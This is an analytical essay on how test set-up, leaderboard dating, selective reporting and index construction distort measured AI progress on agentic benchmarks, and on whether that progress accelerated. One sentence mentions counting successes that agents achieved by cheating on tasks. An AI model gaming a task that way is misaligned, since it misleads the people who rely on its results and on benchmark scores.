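*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in July 2026 with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, including specialist business and finance sites. The test had three versions. In one, agents only had to reach the right page. In another, agents also received written instructions for operating the site. The hardest version had 100 tasks that required agents to find the right page and extract the correct answer from it. Agents could not use search engines. People judged the runs.

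Scores were low again. When agents only had to reach the right page, the best of the six, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro controlling a browser, succeeded on 37.1% of tasks, and the average was 21.1%. On the hardest version, scores ranged from 6% to 21%.

However, WebRetriever does not replicate the finding that newer harnesses are no better than SeeAct. SeeAct came last, at 9.2%, while Browser Use scored 24.0%. Browser Use may have improved since the earlier study, or SeeAct may have lost its advantage when the tasks no longer came mostly from Mind2Web. Dong and colleagues' harness results may also depend on the model inside each harness, so they are weak evidence about harnesses alone.

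Model release dates matter more for measuring progress. WebRetriever appeared in July 2026, but its best agents ran on models from 2025. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was a year behind the frontier and models improve by 2 log-odds a year, the best model at publication would have scored about 81% instead of 37%. If a developer entered such a model a week after the benchmark's launch, a chart arranged by publication date would show a gain of 44 points in a week. A chart arranged by model release date would spread the same gain over a year.

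WebRetriever also measures how much a better set-up raises scores. On tasks where agents only had to reach a page, giving them the site instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 40.9% to 49.2% and Claude 4.5's from 31.3% to 39.7%, according to the researchers' automatic judge. The models themselves were unchanged. Developers who study a public benchmark's tasks can write what they learn about the websites into their harness's prompts, and are likely to get some of the same benefit.

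### One model, two scores

The clearest evidence of how set-up affects scores comes from cases where one tester ran the same model twice. In the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI corrected GPT-5.3-Codex's score on OSWorld-Verified, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The score rose from 64.7% to 74.0% after OpenAI added a setting that keeps images at their original resolution.

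GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, 10 points above the score first announced for its predecessor. When OpenAI retested the predecessor under the same conditions, the gap was 1 point, so about 90% of the apparent gain came from the image setting. OpenAI deserves credit for the retest, since readers comparing the two announcements would otherwise have overestimated the gain. OpenAI did not restate GPT-5.2's earlier score of 47.3% in the same way, so some of the 28-point gain since that model may also come from the set-up.

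OpenAI mentions other differences in its notes. On GDPval, which compares models' work products with those of professionals, it ran GPT-5.4 with somewhat higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2. On BrowseComp, a test of persistent web searching, it tested the two models at different times and says the scores also reflect changes in its search system and the internet. For GPT-5.4, it also blocked more websites with leaked answers, which should have made the test harder for the newer model.

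The largest gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The rapid rise in scores on this test was the strongest sign of acceleration among the eight benchmarks compared earlier. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's limited input, and published both results on the same day. OpenAI said the model saturates the benchmark, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other developers' models.

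Both scores are useful. Customers who use Astra with OpenAI's features get the system that scored 99.9%, so the lower score understates what they can do with it on such puzzles. But the launch score of 0.5% came from a different model without those features. A chart that runs from 0.5% to 99.9% shows a pace of about 24 log-odds a year, double the 11.6 shown with the lower score, and the difference is entirely due to the change of harness. Log-odds exaggerate gains close to 100%, but a one-day jump of 37 percentage points is large on any scale.

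Scoring rules can change results as much as harnesses do. OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to the desktop test, launched with a best score of 20.6%, which counts only tasks the agent completes in full. Another published score, 72.6%, includes partial credit and comes from a different model. Readers can learn almost nothing about progress by comparing the two. If each task has ten checks and an agent passes each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it scores 85% with partial credit and about 20% if it has to pass all ten.

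Dong and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the requirements on a set of 100 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page on 43% of the tasks, but also extracted the right answer on only 21%. Claude 4.5 scored 34% and 16%. Testers also have to decide how to count successes that an agent achieved by cheating, and this choice affects METR's time horizons as well.

### When independent runs understate ability

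Independent tests are not always more accurate than developers' own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 56.3% of Online-Mind2Web when Xue and colleagues ran it with computer-control tools, but 38.3% at best when the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran it at its standard setting in a general-purpose web harness. Neither team works for Anthropic, yet their scores differ by 18 points, as much as many developers' scores differ from outsiders'. The judging may have differed too, but the leaderboard probably understates what Claude 3.7 could do with tools better suited to it.

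The Princeton team tested ten of its model configurations in two harnesses each. The two scores for the same configuration differ by 7.9 points on average, and by more than 13 for one version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The best score in any harness rose three points, from 39.3% for a model released in February 2025 to 42.3% for one released in August 2025. That gain is less than half the average difference between harnesses. It is also about the size of the uncertainty in a single score, so the leaderboard can't show whether agents improved on this test during those six months.

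Independent testers have to limit their spending. The leaderboard team ran each agent once, and the run for Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness has a listed cost of $1,577. Some listed costs are twice the real ones, according to the leaderboard page, but even half of that is a lot for a single score. The team also limited the reasoning of models from companies other than OpenAI to between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, or a few thousand words at most. Such limits especially hurt reasoning models, which do better by working through a problem at length. A test with a fixed budget can therefore miss a real speed-up in progress that came with reasoning models.

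Epoch AI's earlier independent scores on SWE-bench Verified were also too low, as its upgraded set-up later showed. The faulty tasks that Wang and colleagues removed from coding benchmarks lower scores no matter who runs the test. Wang and colleagues report that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes affecting 22 tasks. Once maintainers adopt such fixes, earlier and later scores come from different versions of the test.

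Rigid scoring programs can understate progress. Xue and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which people re-judged agents' runs on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites. WebArena's official program, which checks results against fixed rules, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30.8%, while people gave it 55.1%. Llama 3.3, a weaker model, got 18.4% from the program and 22.4% from people.

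The gap between the two models was 33 points when people graded the runs and 12 points when the official program did. In log-odds, the program's gap is less than half as large. If the program also rejects more of the correct solutions from other strong models, the official WebArena curve is too flat. The samples were small, probably well under 100 runs for each model, and the pattern isn't universal. On VisualWebArena, a related test that depends on images, the program scored Claude 3.7 only about 4 points lower than people did.

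Some developers' scores are also reliable. Liu and Han usually found only small differences between widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, so a developer's choice among them could not have inflated its score by much. Developers sometimes publish results unfavorable to themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, below the 77.3% of the older GPT-5.3-Codex. *Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) lists Browser Use's agent at 72.9 points on the company's current test of 180 long tasks, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6. But Browser Use came first on the test's January version, which the company also built.

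### Which way the bias runs

The same gap can make progress look faster or slower, depending on when the set-up changes. A curve that starts with the run by the benchmark's builders and continues with developers' entries is too steep, mostly in the first months after launch. A curve made only of developers' scores is too steep whenever a developer improves its set-up between models without retesting the older model. A curve from one outside tester with a fixed harness avoids both problems, but it can be too flat if newer models need tools or reasoning budgets that the harness doesn't allow.

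The size of the error varies widely. Each row of the table shows one model on the same benchmark under two conditions. The last column converts the gap into the time it would take to close at a steady 2 log-odds of progress a year.

| Benchmark | Model or agent | What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRetriever | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Site instructions added | 40.9% | 49.2% | 2 months |
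| OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.3-Codex | Image resolution | 64.7% | 74.0% | 3 months |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | Harness | 32.0% | 42.3% | 3 months |
| Online-Mind2Web | Operator | Model used as judge | 58.3% | 71.8% | 4 months |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Program or human judges | 30.8% | 55.1% | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's features | 62.7% | 99.9% | 38 months |

Except on ARC-AGI-3, these gaps equal two to six months of progress, enough to distort a comparison between two consecutive models or the first year of a benchmark's curve. They matter much less over three years, because a single six-month change adds about a sixth to the measured pace, though several changes in the same direction would add more. Separately, developers could make recent results look better still by choosing which benchmarks to report.

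Differences in test set-up could explain an acceleration after 2024 only if the gap between plain and tuned testing had grown, and the evidence that it did is weak. The largest early gap is from 2024, when the SWE-agent harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench by 2.4 log-odds. Most later gaps are smaller. ARC-AGI-3 is a large exception, but it is one benchmark, and scores on it in the standard harness had already risen faster than scores on any of the 2023 benchmarks.

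## Leaderboard dates and missing entries

An analyst drawing a frontier curve needs a date for every score and can plot only the scores that someone chose to publish. The choice of dates and the missing scores can change the curve's slope even if every published score is accurate.

### Which date an entry carries

A leaderboard entry can have at least four dates: when the model was released, when the test was run, when the result later reached the leaderboard, and when a paper or announcement subsequently described it. The harness also has its own date. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) cites an Amazon entry whose folder name contains both 9 May 2024, for the entry, and 30 April 2024, for the version of the agent.

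Nine days hardly matter, but months can pass between a model's release and the best score that anyone gets with it. In a later study, Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined all 79 entries on SWE-bench Lite and all 133 on SWE-bench Verified as of 18 September 2025. Three of the high scores on Verified show how much the choice of date matters:

| Agent | Main model | Score | Leaderboard date | Model released |
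|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScope | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.4% | February 2025 | June 2024, updated October 2024 |
| Refact.ai | Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | June 2025 | May 2025 |
| EPAM | Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | August 2025 | May 2025 |

By leaderboard date, the score rises 13.4 points in six months, or 1.3 log-odds a year. By model release date, it rises 1.1 log-odds a year if AgentScope used the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.7 if it used the June version. Dating by model release also puts the last two entries in the same month, so the gain between June and August becomes a difference between two agents with the same main model.

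Model release dates track only the model's progress, as the early SWE-bench scores showed. To track the progress of whole agents, it is better to use the later of the model's and the harness's release dates, because nobody could have used the agent before both existed. A constant delay shifts the whole curve to the right, and the slope changes only when the delay grows or shrinks. In the table, the delay was at least four months for AgentScope, one for Refact.ai and three for EPAM.

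Sometimes the model's date is unavailable. SWE-bench doesn't require submitters to explain how they obtained their results, and Martinez and Franch could not identify the model behind 18 entries on Verified and 9 on Lite. An analyst who plots scores by model release has to leave out those 27 entries.

### Entries that arrive together

A batch of late entries can look like a burst of progress. Suppose agents improve by 8 points every three months, from 30% to 62% over a year, but their developers all submit in the same month because a leaderboard has become popular. Plotted by submission date, the best score rises 32 points in a month.

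Verified had a rush of entries in the autumn of 2024. Martinez and Franch report that it caught up with Lite in two months, and by mid-November each had 41 entries, a total Lite had taken 13 months to reach. The rush began in mid-September, as OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so a chart by submission date would show a crowd of new results just when agents are supposed to have started improving faster. However, some of the October and November entries scored well below the best at the time.

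Late entries can also make progress look slower. In August 2025, Verified received a batch of results for many models run with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. Most of the scores were far below the best, so they left the frontier curve unchanged but would have lowered a monthly average. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to models' scores on each benchmark over time. Where the line sloped downwards, they ignored the slope because they assumed that weaker models had recently joined.

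The mix of submitters can also shift scores. The SWE-bench team submitted the first leaderboard results, and academic groups made the other early entries. Companies became more active later, and account for 41% of the entries on Lite and 56% on the newer Verified. On Verified, the median entry from a small company scored 53.2%, compared with 36.4% for academic entries. So a leaderboard's typical score can rise because companies with more money or better harnesses have joined it. The gap probably overstates this effect, because three academic institutions made 39 of the 42 academic entries, and academic groups often tested a single harness with several models, including weak ones.

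### Curves without a past

To show that progress sped up, an analyst needs to know the rate of progress before the supposed change. A benchmark published in 2025 can't provide a rate for earlier years unless someone tests older models on it.

Most of the newest agentic benchmarks are too recent to show whether progress has sped up. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in their 2025 release announcements. All 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks came out in 2025. Of the 13 for tool orchestration (choosing and combining tools), seven came out in 2025 and five in 2024. By contrast, 11 of the mathematics benchmarks came out in 2023. A chart of the planning benchmarks can show that scores are rising quickly, but not that they are rising faster than in 2023.

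When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it also ran several existing open-source agents on the new tasks, including SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and Agentless. The leaderboard gives these results the dates of the agents' earlier entries on SWE-bench Lite, so Verified's curve begins before the benchmark existed. The first entries were academic and reached about 20%, and companies began to submit in May and June 2024. If the best score was 20% in May 2024, it rose by about 2.6 log-odds a year from then until AgentScope's 63.4%. From AgentScope to EPAM, it rose by 1.3 log-odds a year.

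With the older agents included, the pace of progress on Verified seems to have halved in 2025. Without them, the record would begin in August 2024, too late for this comparison. The slowdown may not reflect the models, though, because harnesses contributed a lot to the early gains and faulty tasks may have held down the later scores. The 20% is also an approximate figure for a whole group of entries. Still, this leaderboard shows no sign of acceleration between 2024 and the summer of 2025.

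A single back-filled score can be useful. Epoch AI extended its capability index back to March 2022 by adding a GPT-3.5 result from an earlier analysis. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, but had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. It warns that such a short record makes a change of pace hard to detect, so the lack of acceleration is weaker evidence than it first appears.

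Back-filling works less well when old models solve almost nothing. The lowest score on SWE-bench Lite is one task out of 300 (0.33%), from GPT-3.5 or its predecessor. If the model had solved two tasks, its log-odds would be 0.7 higher, or about four months of progress at 2 log-odds a year. A slope that starts from such a score depends heavily on luck. Outsiders also cannot run old models once companies withdraw them.

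### Release frequency

Suppose a company has finished an upgrade that would raise the best score on a benchmark from 40% to 60%. It could release the whole upgrade in six months, or release it as ten smaller upgrades of 2 points each over the same period. Either way, it ends up with the same model on the same date. A single release would leave the frontier curve flat for six months and then make it jump, while ten releases would set a new record every 18 days. Headlines about those records would make progress look much faster.

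Release frequency also changes the average height of the curve. With one release, the best published score is 40% throughout the six months, while with ten it averages about 49%. So if companies switch from rare large releases to frequent small ones, the curve rises by up to half of one large upgrade, even though the underlying models improve at the same pace. This rise happens only once, but an analyst who split the data at the switch could mistake it for an acceleration.

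Epoch AI removes this effect by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. In the example, both release schedules then produce almost the same line from 40% to 60%. Epoch AI still found the acceleration after this correction, so release frequency alone probably doesn't explain it.

Interpolation can't correct for how long developers hold back finished models. If that delay shrank from six months to two over two years of releases, the chart would show 28 months of development in 24, and progress would look about 17% faster than it was. Outsiders rarely know when a model was finished, so they can't easily measure this effect.

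### The best of many attempts

A frontier curve rises with the number of attempts even if no agent improves. Suppose every entry has the same true score and chance varies the results with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of 10 entries will be 4.6 points above the true score, and the best of 100 will be 7.5 points above.

Luck raises the best score most at the start, because the first ten entries add more than the next 90. With a steady flow of entries, luck therefore makes the curve rise quickly and then flatten. It can create an apparent acceleration only when many entries arrive at once. If Verified had gone from 10 equally good entries to 41 in the autumn of 2024, luck would have raised the best score by about 2 points. Near the middle of the scale, that equals about two weeks of progress at 2 log-odds a year, and Verified's scores have risen by much more.

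Entries on a real leaderboard also differ because their harnesses differ. Martinez and Franch found 14 entries on SWE-bench Lite that used GPT-4o alone. Their median score was 28.8% and the best was 39.3%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the median was 41.0% and the best was 48.3%. The best entry was therefore two to three months of progress ahead of the median entry using the same model. A model that many teams have tried will look stronger on a frontier curve than an equally good model that only one team has tried.

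Developers can also test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points over submitting one. On the site's scale, a 50-point gap between two equally good models would wrongly imply that one wins about 57% of their comparisons. According to the paper, only a few preferred companies could test many versions.

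Chatbot Arena isn't an agentic benchmark, and these simulated versions differ in ability as well as luck, so the 50 points don't apply directly to agents. But SWE-bench's tasks are public, so a company can run its agent on them as often as it likes and submit one result. Readers usually can't tell how many runs came before it.

### Which benchmarks developers report

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 benchmarks, and the average gain over the previous model is 10 points with a standard deviation of 5. If the announcement shows only the five largest gains, they will average about 16 points. With 40 benchmarks, the five largest will average about 18. A growing supply of benchmarks can therefore make each new model's improvement look slightly larger, even if announcements still show only five results.

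Baack and colleagues show how much room developers have to choose which benchmarks they report. Of the 139 model releases they found in 2025, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and they counted 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16%.

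Baack and colleagues also found that 36 of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to test its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 that it had created. Of the 36, 52.8% were new in 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the study. They conclude that developers are increasingly highlighting their own tests. The numbers fit that view, but they cover a single year, so they can't show how often developers did this in 2023. The study also covers only public announcements, and a benchmark missing from an announcement may still appear in a longer technical report.

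During 2025, announcements mentioned mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often and agentic skills more often. This shifts readers' attention from older tests with high scores to newer ones where scores can still rise. Developers may have a good reason for this, since they want to measure what their newest models are for.

Developers' technical reports follow a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues collected 416 candidate benchmarks from the reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They dropped all but 158, mostly because they required scores from at least three models. AIME 2025 had scores from 61 models and Humanity's Last Exam from 56. But GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models have long scored near the maximum, had scores from only 10, and the programming test HumanEval from four.

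Frontier developers have stopped reporting some saturated tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with four of the world's highest-ranked models in August 2026. None of the four had a published score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a selection of mathematics problems, while the published scores for the Indian model Sarvam-105B were 90.6% and 98.6% respectively. Agarwal and Jain point out that a missing score can mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer ran it and kept the result private, or that the test didn't apply, but outsiders can't tell which.

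Dropping a test that no longer separates models is reasonable, but it removes the flattest curves from the reported results. On the imaginary benchmarks described earlier, with one launch a year and steady progress, the four oldest tests gain an average of about 24 points in the fifth year. Without the oldest and most saturated one, the average gain is 30. If developers always drop tests at the same age, this raises the average by a similar amount every year and creates no acceleration. If they have started dropping tests sooner, that could create acceleration, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers too few years to check.

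In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gathered developers' scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and filled only 10.3% of the resulting table. If those scores were spread at random, two configurations would share only one or two benchmarks on average. The overlap is larger in practice because some benchmarks are popular, but comparing models from different years often means comparing scores from different benchmarks.

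### Practices that reduce these problems

SWE-bench's maintainers now run many models themselves. For the SWE-bench Bash Only leaderboard, they give every model only a command line and the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. Differences between harnesses no longer affect the comparison, and analysts can plot each score by its model's release date. Each result also lists the harness version. According to SWE-bench's leaderboard notes, results from versions 1.x and 2.x aren't necessarily comparable, because the two versions read the model's commands differently. A curve that mixes them could jump for reasons unrelated to the models.

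This leaderboard can't show progress in harnesses, which are part of what users get. The submissions leaderboard can, so it makes sense to keep both without joining their scores into one curve.

Independent testers can limit selective reporting by publishing every result. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. Its capability index also includes its own test results and scores from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are favorable, and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI tests every model on the same 484 tasks and with the same token limits. Leaving out the other 16 tasks should make little difference, since GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% without them and 59.9% with them.

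Epoch AI still relies on scores reported by developers for some older benchmarks. If developers chose flattering scores, the older models in the index probably look somewhat too strong, which would make later progress look too slow and could hide an acceleration. Selective reporting can also make progress appear to accelerate when it has not.

Artificial Analysis keeps a small set of benchmarks and tests most models on them. The version that Lin and Lin used had 14 benchmarks and 605 model configurations, with scores for 64.2% of the possible pairs. Even if those scores were scattered at random, two configurations would share nearly six benchmarks on average. However, a small set of benchmarks covers a narrower range of skills.

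Lin and Lin took the opposite approach and kept every score that developers had reported in enough detail to use. They estimated models' abilities from 10 selected benchmarks, then from all the benchmarks, and checked how well each estimate predicted rankings on benchmarks they had held back. On their stricter set of models, the average rank correlation rose from 0.804 with the selected benchmarks to 0.839 with all of them. Old and unpopular benchmarks therefore still contain useful information about models. But the method can't recover scores that developers never published, and 38 of the benchmarks in one of their tests had scores from conflicting set-ups.

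Few leaderboards account for repeated attempts. Testers could publish the average of several runs and say how many they made. Running each agent once, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does, avoids picking the best run but makes each score depend more on chance. On leaderboards that accept submissions, developers would have to disclose every run.

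## Indices that link many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only the period between its launch and its saturation, so analysts have to join several to get a long record. Plotting them one after another mixes the models' progress with differences between the tests. An index is meant to avoid this by using models scored on more than one test to compare the tests, then placing every model on one scale. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores come in.

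### How the index joins its tests

The index applies the S-curve formula to every pair of model and benchmark that has a score. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from the scores alone.

Suppose that three imaginary models came out a year apart and that the last one never took the old test:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% |
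| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | – | 88% |

An analyst can set the old test's difficulty at 0 and its discrimination at 1. A score of 73% has log-odds of 1, so A's capability is 1, and B's is 2 by the same calculation. On the new test, the log-odds are −2 for A and 0 for B. B is one unit more capable than A and its log-odds are 2 higher, so the new test's discrimination is 2. The new test's difficulty is 2, the same as B's capability, because B scored exactly 50%. C's log-odds on the new test are 2. Dividing by the discrimination gives 1, so C's capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, or 3.

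Capability therefore grew by one unit each year. Someone who followed the old test until B came out, then switched to B, would have seen a gain of 15 points followed by one of 38, and would probably have reported an acceleration.

Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, look for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. They start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, and a standard fitting program then adjusts them. They also add a small penalty on large values, called regularization, to keep a few odd scores from producing extreme estimates. WinoGrande, a common-sense test, sets both the unit of discrimination and the zero point for difficulty.

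Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It refits the whole index when new benchmark results arrive, so adding a benchmark can slightly change the past trend, including the values of models that nobody has retested.

### Why launch timing should drop out

The fit uses neither the models' release dates nor the benchmarks' launch dates. It gives a higher difficulty to a benchmark on which the best model scores 5% at launch than to one on which the best model scores 70%. If a benchmark's scores climb unusually fast because its tasks are all about equally hard, the fit gives it a higher discrimination, so each point gained counts for less capability. After developers stop reporting a saturated benchmark, its old scores still help to place the older models. Steady progress should then produce a straight line no matter which benchmarks builders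 launched or when.

Linking benchmarks this way works only if enough models have informative scores on both old and new tests. In the example, A and B took both. If A had scored 0% on the new test, the table would not have been enough to work out that test's discrimination. Ho and colleagues collected scores for only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so many of the links are indirect.

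The links across 2024 are especially sparse. Ho and colleagues list 17 benchmarks released before 2024 and 22 released in April 2024 or later. Only one, GPQA Diamond, came out between November 2022 and March 2024. All the tests of models working as agents, such as SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, Cybench and Terminal-Bench, date from April 2024 or later. Before then, the index relies mostly on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

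The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and therefore the capability of any model that does well on them. This would make recent progress look faster than it was.

### What the index leaves out

Ho and colleagues exclude results from the many harnesses built specially for SWE-bench Verified. Such a harness usually has a score on only one benchmark, so it does little to link benchmarks, and it could make its model look better than it is on other tasks. Excluding these results removes much of the gain from harnesses that makes early SWE-bench scores hard to interpret. The index therefore measures models more than agents as people use them.

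Epoch AI takes some scores from outside sources, and these generally come from different harnesses for different models. When a model has several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. This gives widely tested models an advantage, though probably a small one.

The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each skill counts in an index. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, the skill it tests would count about twice as much. The same happens when several teams independently publish tests of one skill. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. The preference for unsaturated benchmarks favours newer tests, which concentrate on the skills that builders find interesting at the time.

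Even so, the index predicts other results well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that have a METR time horizon to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. When they tested the line on the remaining models, capability accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data, and SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average. This is good evidence that the index captures something that single benchmarks miss, but it doesn't rule out a distortion shared by the index and the time horizons.

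### A break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues test for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines, with one break between them, to the models that set a new capability record. They choose the break date that gives the best fit and count an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

On simulated data, the method detected a real doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months at moderate noise. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the speed-up did. Detection took about four times as long at four times the baseline noise as at half the baseline. In its own account of the work, Epoch AI presents a detected speed-up as a possible early warning that AI systems are speeding up AI research.

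The same method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with steady progress, which limits its use as an early warning. If it catches 90% of real accelerations, an alarm should raise someone's confidence that progress has accelerated from 50% to only about 70%.

On the real scores, capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the paper's threshold of 2. Epoch AI's later page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts the increase at about 90%, with data to December 2025. Both estimates are close to a doubling, and the threshold is arbitrary, so the narrow miss means little.

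The date is odd because the first reasoning models appeared five months after April 2024. The estimated capabilities of four well-known models suggest why the break might come early:

| Model | Released | Estimated capability | Gain per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 0.17 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 | 1.4 |
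| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.53 |

Capability jumped by 0.35 units in the three months before o1-mini, a reasoning model, and then kept growing faster than before. A fit made of two lines that must meet at the break can't reproduce a sudden jump. In the closest fit, the second line starts rising steeply some months before the jump, which would put the break in the spring of 2024 even if the change came in September.

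The table exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out. Claude 2, released four months later, has a capability of only 1.40. Measuring from GPT-4 makes progress over the following year look slow, and the slope for the whole period before the break is about twice the 0.17 in the table.

Ho and colleagues also asked what someone would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend. They chose that date because it was the worst possible moment for such a forecast, yet the forecast would have been only slightly too low for the following year. This suggests that the change, while real on this scale, wasn't enormous over its first year.

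### Four measures, eight curves

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a test designed to avoid some of these problems. The study compared how well different curves predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. Comparing how well they fit past data would have shown little, because a curve that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight line.

It used four measures:

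| Measure | What goes into it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on many benchmarks, from March 2022 | Faster |
| METR time horizon | Logarithm of the 50% time horizon | Faster |
| Mathematics index | Individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | Faster |
| WeirdML V2 index | Accuracy on unusual machine-learning problems | No change |

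The study tried eight curves for each measure. Three use straight lines: a single line for all models, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that may bend once. The other five accelerate continuously, ranging from a curve whose slope grows only logarithmically to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record and predicted the later scores. It then added one observation at a time and predicted again, until the data ran out. It compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. Each measure needed a minimum amount of early data, so predictions start in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI also removed observations, or blocks of days, to see whether the ranking of the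 curves depended on a few of them.

On the three measures that showed an acceleration, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This pattern matches the one in the table of four models. The results held across all four ways of preparing the data.

Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well as the best-scoring curve on each measure, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the growth rate. This matters for forecasts because a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola can fit the same few years and then diverge widely. The best-scoring curve also used information that the others did not, in the form of labels identifying which models are reasoning models. People know that these labels matter only because reasoning models turned out so well.

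Epoch AI adds that "reasoning model" isn't a clearly defined category. Within the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, relying more on reinforcement learning, and having models write out their reasoning. The study can date the change to that period but can't separate these causes.

The three measures that sped up are also not fully independent, because MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME are all in the capabilities index too. A quirk in those tests would appear in both places. Agreement among the three measures is stronger evidence than one measure alone, but weaker than agreement among three unrelated measures.

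### What WeirdML adds

WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. The record from before reasoning models is also short, which could hide a break in the trend.

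Epoch AI's broader caveat is that the three measures showing acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately targeted both, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check automatically.

WeirdML is harder to explain than this caveat suggests, because it is also an automatically scored programming test. If the lack of a speed-up there is real, the acceleration is narrower than "programming and mathematics" and depends on how closely a test resembles what developers train for. The acceleration is still relevant to agents, because most agentic coding benchmarks let a model run its code, read the errors and try again many times, which developers do train for.

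### The case that sharper tests bent the index

Lewis argues that the index may bend upward even if AI progress has not sped up. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 together with many new tests that suit them, and these tests appear to discriminate more sharply. In the index's own estimates, benchmarks from 2024 onward discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Regularization pulls all the discrimination estimates towards zero, and without it the ratio is about 2.

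Higher discrimination should cause a bend only if the fit doesn't fully correct for it. The fit did correct for the new test's higher discrimination in the example with models A, B and C. Had the analyst used a discrimination of 1.5 for that test instead of 2, model C would have come out 1.33 units above B, and steady progress would have looked a third faster.

If the true ratio of discriminations is 2, the index uses 1.5, and the penalty distorts nothing else, steady progress would appear to speed up by a third. Dividing the index's speed-up of 1.95 times by 1.33 leaves about 1.46. On this rough calculation, the penalty could explain a substantial part of the acceleration, but not most of it. It could explain nearly all of it only if the index treated a twofold difference in discrimination as no difference.

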